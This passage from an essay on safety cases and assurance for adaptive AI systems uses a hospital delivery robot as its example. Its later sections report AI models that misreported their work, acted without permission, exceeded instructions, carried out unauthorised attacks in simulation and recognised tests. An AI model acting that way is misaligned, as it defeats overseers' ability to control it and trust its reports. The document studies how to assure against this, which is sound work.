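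*How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008), the slides for an earlier talk, gives an example of the difficulty. Aviation standards require a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. The measure could be evidence of good testing or of good requirements, and an assessor who does not know which cannot tell what to accept instead when the software learns. Rushby also pointed out that DO-178B, the aviation software standard, is about correctness. Engineers analyse a description of the system for safety, then show that the code matches the description exactly. Software that changes in flight soon stops matching its description, so he proposed checking instead that it remains safe.

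Rushby wrote the logic of a safety case as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C,

which means that claim C follows from the system S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If an assumption fails, the claim may still be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it. He therefore recommended monitoring the assumptions while the system runs. Monitoring the software's detailed requirements is less useful, because a system can be in a bad state without violating any of them. His example was an Airbus A340 that ran critically low on fuel in some tanks in 2005. Two computers managed the fuel, and both had faults. The aircraft gave control to the one it judged healthier, although that one could not send its commands, and the backup did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

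A simple monitor also permits a different reliability calculation. Earlier, the hospital could multiply the failure rates of the robot and the scan only if the two failed independently. But a small, formally verified program can be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the lock program is perfect, and the robot goes to the wrong room once in 1,000 deliveries. Multiplying the remaining 1% doubt by the robot's failure rate again gives one in 100,000. Rushby argues that this multiplication is valid because a program's perfection does not depend on which delivery goes wrong. However, the 99% is a judgement, and even a perfect lock will open for the wrong person if a patient is wearing someone else's wristband.

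### The search for confirming evidence

Rushby accepted that a large argument can seem plausible and still contain flaws. He proposed automatic tools to check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Such a tool would find the gap in the robot's case only if somebody had included the five items in the model.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Her remedy is to require analysts to look for ways the system could cause harm.

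In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A hospital whose robot has made 30,000 deliveries without harm could easily make the same mistake.

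The objection is a reason to pay somebody to attack the case. It is not a reason to prefer prescriptive standards, because developers can also go through a list of required documents without looking for danger. Some newer methods, including Bloomfield and Rushby's, have authors record specific doubts, called defeaters, and answer each one. "The nurse may take the wrong item from the drawer" would be a defeater for the robot's case. An assessor can learn a lot from the list of defeaters, and should be suspicious if it is empty.

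### What the published methods require

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 with Koopman as principal author. It requires an independently assessed safety case that covers the product's whole life. It includes long lists of hazards and topics that the developer must either address or justify leaving out, which partly meets Leveson's objection. It does not set pass marks, so the developer has to justify its own.

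ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under this standard, manufacturers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, show that their training and test data suit the component's requirements, and assemble the results into an assurance argument.

The University of York produced the other two methods. In AMLAS (2021), a developer works through six stages, which cover a machine-learning component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. SACE (2022) applies to a whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Its eight stages include finding hazardous scenarios and arguing that the system stays safe when it leaves its intended context.

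| Method | What happens when something changes after release | Use for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The developer analyses each change and updates the case; indicators measured in use show when a claim is false | The whole robot |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The manufacturer monitors the AI in the field and reassesses it before introducing a modified version | A model to borrow from, since the robot is not a road vehicle |
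| AMLAS | The developer returns to the stages that the change affects | The detector that recognises people |
| SACE | The developer returns to the stages that the change affects | The whole robot on its wards |

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. It therefore suits the robot's detector much better than a planner that searches a domain model and has no training data, or a planner that continues to learn on the wards. All four methods handle a monthly update more easily than learning between updates. UL 4600's indicators come closest to covering both. For example, if the supplier claims that the robot goes to the wrong room less than once in 1,000 deliveries, counting mismatched scans can show that the claim has become false, whatever caused the change.

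### Letting data from use weaken a claim

In a dynamic assurance case, software links claims to operational data, so a claim can lose support, or the hospital can withdraw it, before the next review. Some versions monitor the case's assumptions. Others calculate confidence in each claim and reopen the claim when confidence falls below a threshold.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the robot goes to the wrong room no more than once in 1,000 deliveries. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the true rate is either one in 1,000 or, if something has gone wrong, one in 200. In a week of 700 deliveries, the first rate would produce 0.7 mismatched scans on average and the second 3.5. She can then use Bayes' rule to update her confidence based on the number of mismatched scans she observes.

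| Mismatched scans in the week | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 33% |

With a threshold of 90%, the third mismatch would suspend the claim, and the robot would stop carrying medicine until engineers found the cause. If the assessor had started at 99%, she would still have been at 93% after three mismatches, above the threshold. The number depends heavily on the assessor's initial judgement, even though it looks objective.

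Carrying the confidence forward from week to week causes a worse problem. After ten weeks without a mismatch, the confidence would be so close to 100% that even ten mismatches in the eleventh week would hardly reduce it. The calculation is valid only if the robot's error rate never changes, which is not a safe assumption for an adaptive system. The hospital could start each week at 95% again, or give old data less weight. It should also let the software suspend claims but require a person to restore them.

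### What researchers have built so far

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose an assurance framework that covers design, operation and later changes. They have built the design part and tried it on an illustrative scenario where a robot visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A separate controller, the safety wrapper, slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. A model checker confirmed that the model of this controller, which has 209 states in the untimed analysis, can never get stuck.

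They also wrote a program that keeps the safety case consistent with some of the proofs. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the program runs a probabilistic model checker and rewrites the matching part of the argument. Earlier research that they cite found that people mostly maintain safety cases by hand, at high cost and with errors. Engineers still have to manually link the results of the other model checker and label the claims that need evidence from operation.

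The program can correctly copy a formula and its result into the safety case, but a person has to check that the formula matches its description. One published property is described as requiring the robot to enter its slower "caution" mode whenever it meets warning-level radiation. The printed formula, P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], instead requires that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in caution mode while radiation is at warning level. A robot could therefore satisfy the formula after ignoring the first warning, as long as it reacted to the second. The formula would also fail for a faultless robot that never met any radiation.

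The other two parts of the framework are still proposals. During operation, monitors would reopen a claim when an assumption failed or confidence dropped. After a change, software would classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain and estimate the cost of renewing its evidence. The framework does not yet cover systems with learning components, which need it most. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave those components for future work.

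*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, audit and record-keeping for machine learning in use. Many proposed an architecture or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic production, and few connected monitoring results to the evidence that regulators want. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which full papers to include, so the selection involved a lot of judgement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for robots and vehicles that contain large general-purpose models. The agenda combines tests, proofs and runtime guards. Its unsolved problems include how to combine the different kinds of evidence and how to certify a system throughout its life.

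A hospital whose robot only makes deliveries could get much of the benefit of a dynamic assurance case today from a spreadsheet that lists each assumption, who checks it and when the last check expires.

### Who approves the system

In the United States, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. The maker knows the system best and can assess a new version fastest, but it loses money every week that release is delayed. The threat of recalls and lawsuits gives it a reason not to release too early, though a weaker one when harm would be hard to trace to the product.

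In European countries, a type-approval authority must approve each car model before it can be sold. The authority does not profit from sales, but it may hesitate to obstruct an important national industry, and it relies on fixed tests that the maker knows in advance. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The fraud became public in 2015, after researchers measured emissions on the road.

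For many medical devices and some machines, the EU uses notified bodies, which are usually private firms designated by a member state. They can employ specialists a small authority could not afford. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm, so the firm may lose customers if it is strict, though it may also lose its designation if it is careless. A notified body would carry out the outside assessment that the EU's machinery rules require for safety functions that keep learning.

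Developers of general AI models mostly decide for themselves whether the evidence is enough for release, with some outside tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Neither sells competing models, but evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Gray Swan, a startup that ranks models by their weaknesses, funds its own public assessments and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's models did badly in the published results, which is some evidence that the relationship has not made Gray Swan lenient.

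None of these evaluators can forbid a release. The hospital can refuse to buy the robot, which gives it more power over its supplier than the evaluators have over OpenAI. But the hospital also wants the savings, so the manager whose budget depends on the robot should not approve it.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's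 head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

The model had improved in another respect, since it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. A delivery robot faces the same trade-off when a corridor is closed. A planner that gives up easily will leave the medicine undelivered, while a more persistent one may take a short cut through an isolation ward. The average of the persistence and scope scores could therefore rise while the robot became more dangerous. A safety case treats staying out of isolation wards as a separate claim, so greater persistence cannot compensate for failing it.

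The decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a commercially important release a day before its annual conference for software developers. However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents exceeded their instructions. OpenAI also set the bar, ran the tests and judged the results, and Jain's statement did not define the bar in numbers.

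The predecessor's record shows why outside tests matter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests used different scenarios, so both results may be correct, but an assessor who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that the problem was solved.

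OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Commentator thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This problem is close to one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. It may have been much milder this time, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI changed its standard.

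GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in use. This suggests that a test can help an assessor compare two versions even when its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in use.

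A release decision can also come too late. Mint reports that many of OpenAI's publicly known incidents involved internal models that it never meant to release. OpenAI now requires what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use. The hospital's supplier likewise needs a smaller safety case before its first supervised trial, because patients will be in the corridor during the trial.

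### Questions for the assessor

An assessor should ask the supplier and the hospital the questions below. Any answer in the second column should block approval, however good the other answers are.

| Question | Answer that should block approval |
|---|---|
| What exactly do you claim? | "The robot is safe", with no stated tasks, places or failure rate |
| Which version does the evidence cover? | A version that differs from the one on sale, with no analysis of the differences |
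| Who checks each assumption, and how often? | Nobody checks one whose failure could injure a patient |
| How did you try to prove the claim wrong? | "We ran the standard tests and found no problems" |
| Which results come from people who do not gain from the sale? | None, for a claim whose failure could kill |
| Has any safety property got worse since the last version? | Yes, but the average score has improved |
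| Could the planner tell that you were testing it? | Nobody has looked, and there are no results from ordinary use |
| What happens when data from the wards contradict a claim? | The robot carries on until the next scheduled review |
| What happens to an urgent medicine if the robot stops? | Staff will deal with it, though nobody has timed them |
| Who can suspend the robot, and how quickly? | Only the supplier, during office hours |
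| When does the approval end? | It has no end date and no list of changes that cancel it |

A blocking answer does not have to end the project, because the supplier can often make a smaller claim that its evidence supports. If nobody can show that the drawer protects five patients' medicines at once, the assessor can still approve the robot to carry linen, and to carry one patient's medicine at a time if the rest of the case holds.
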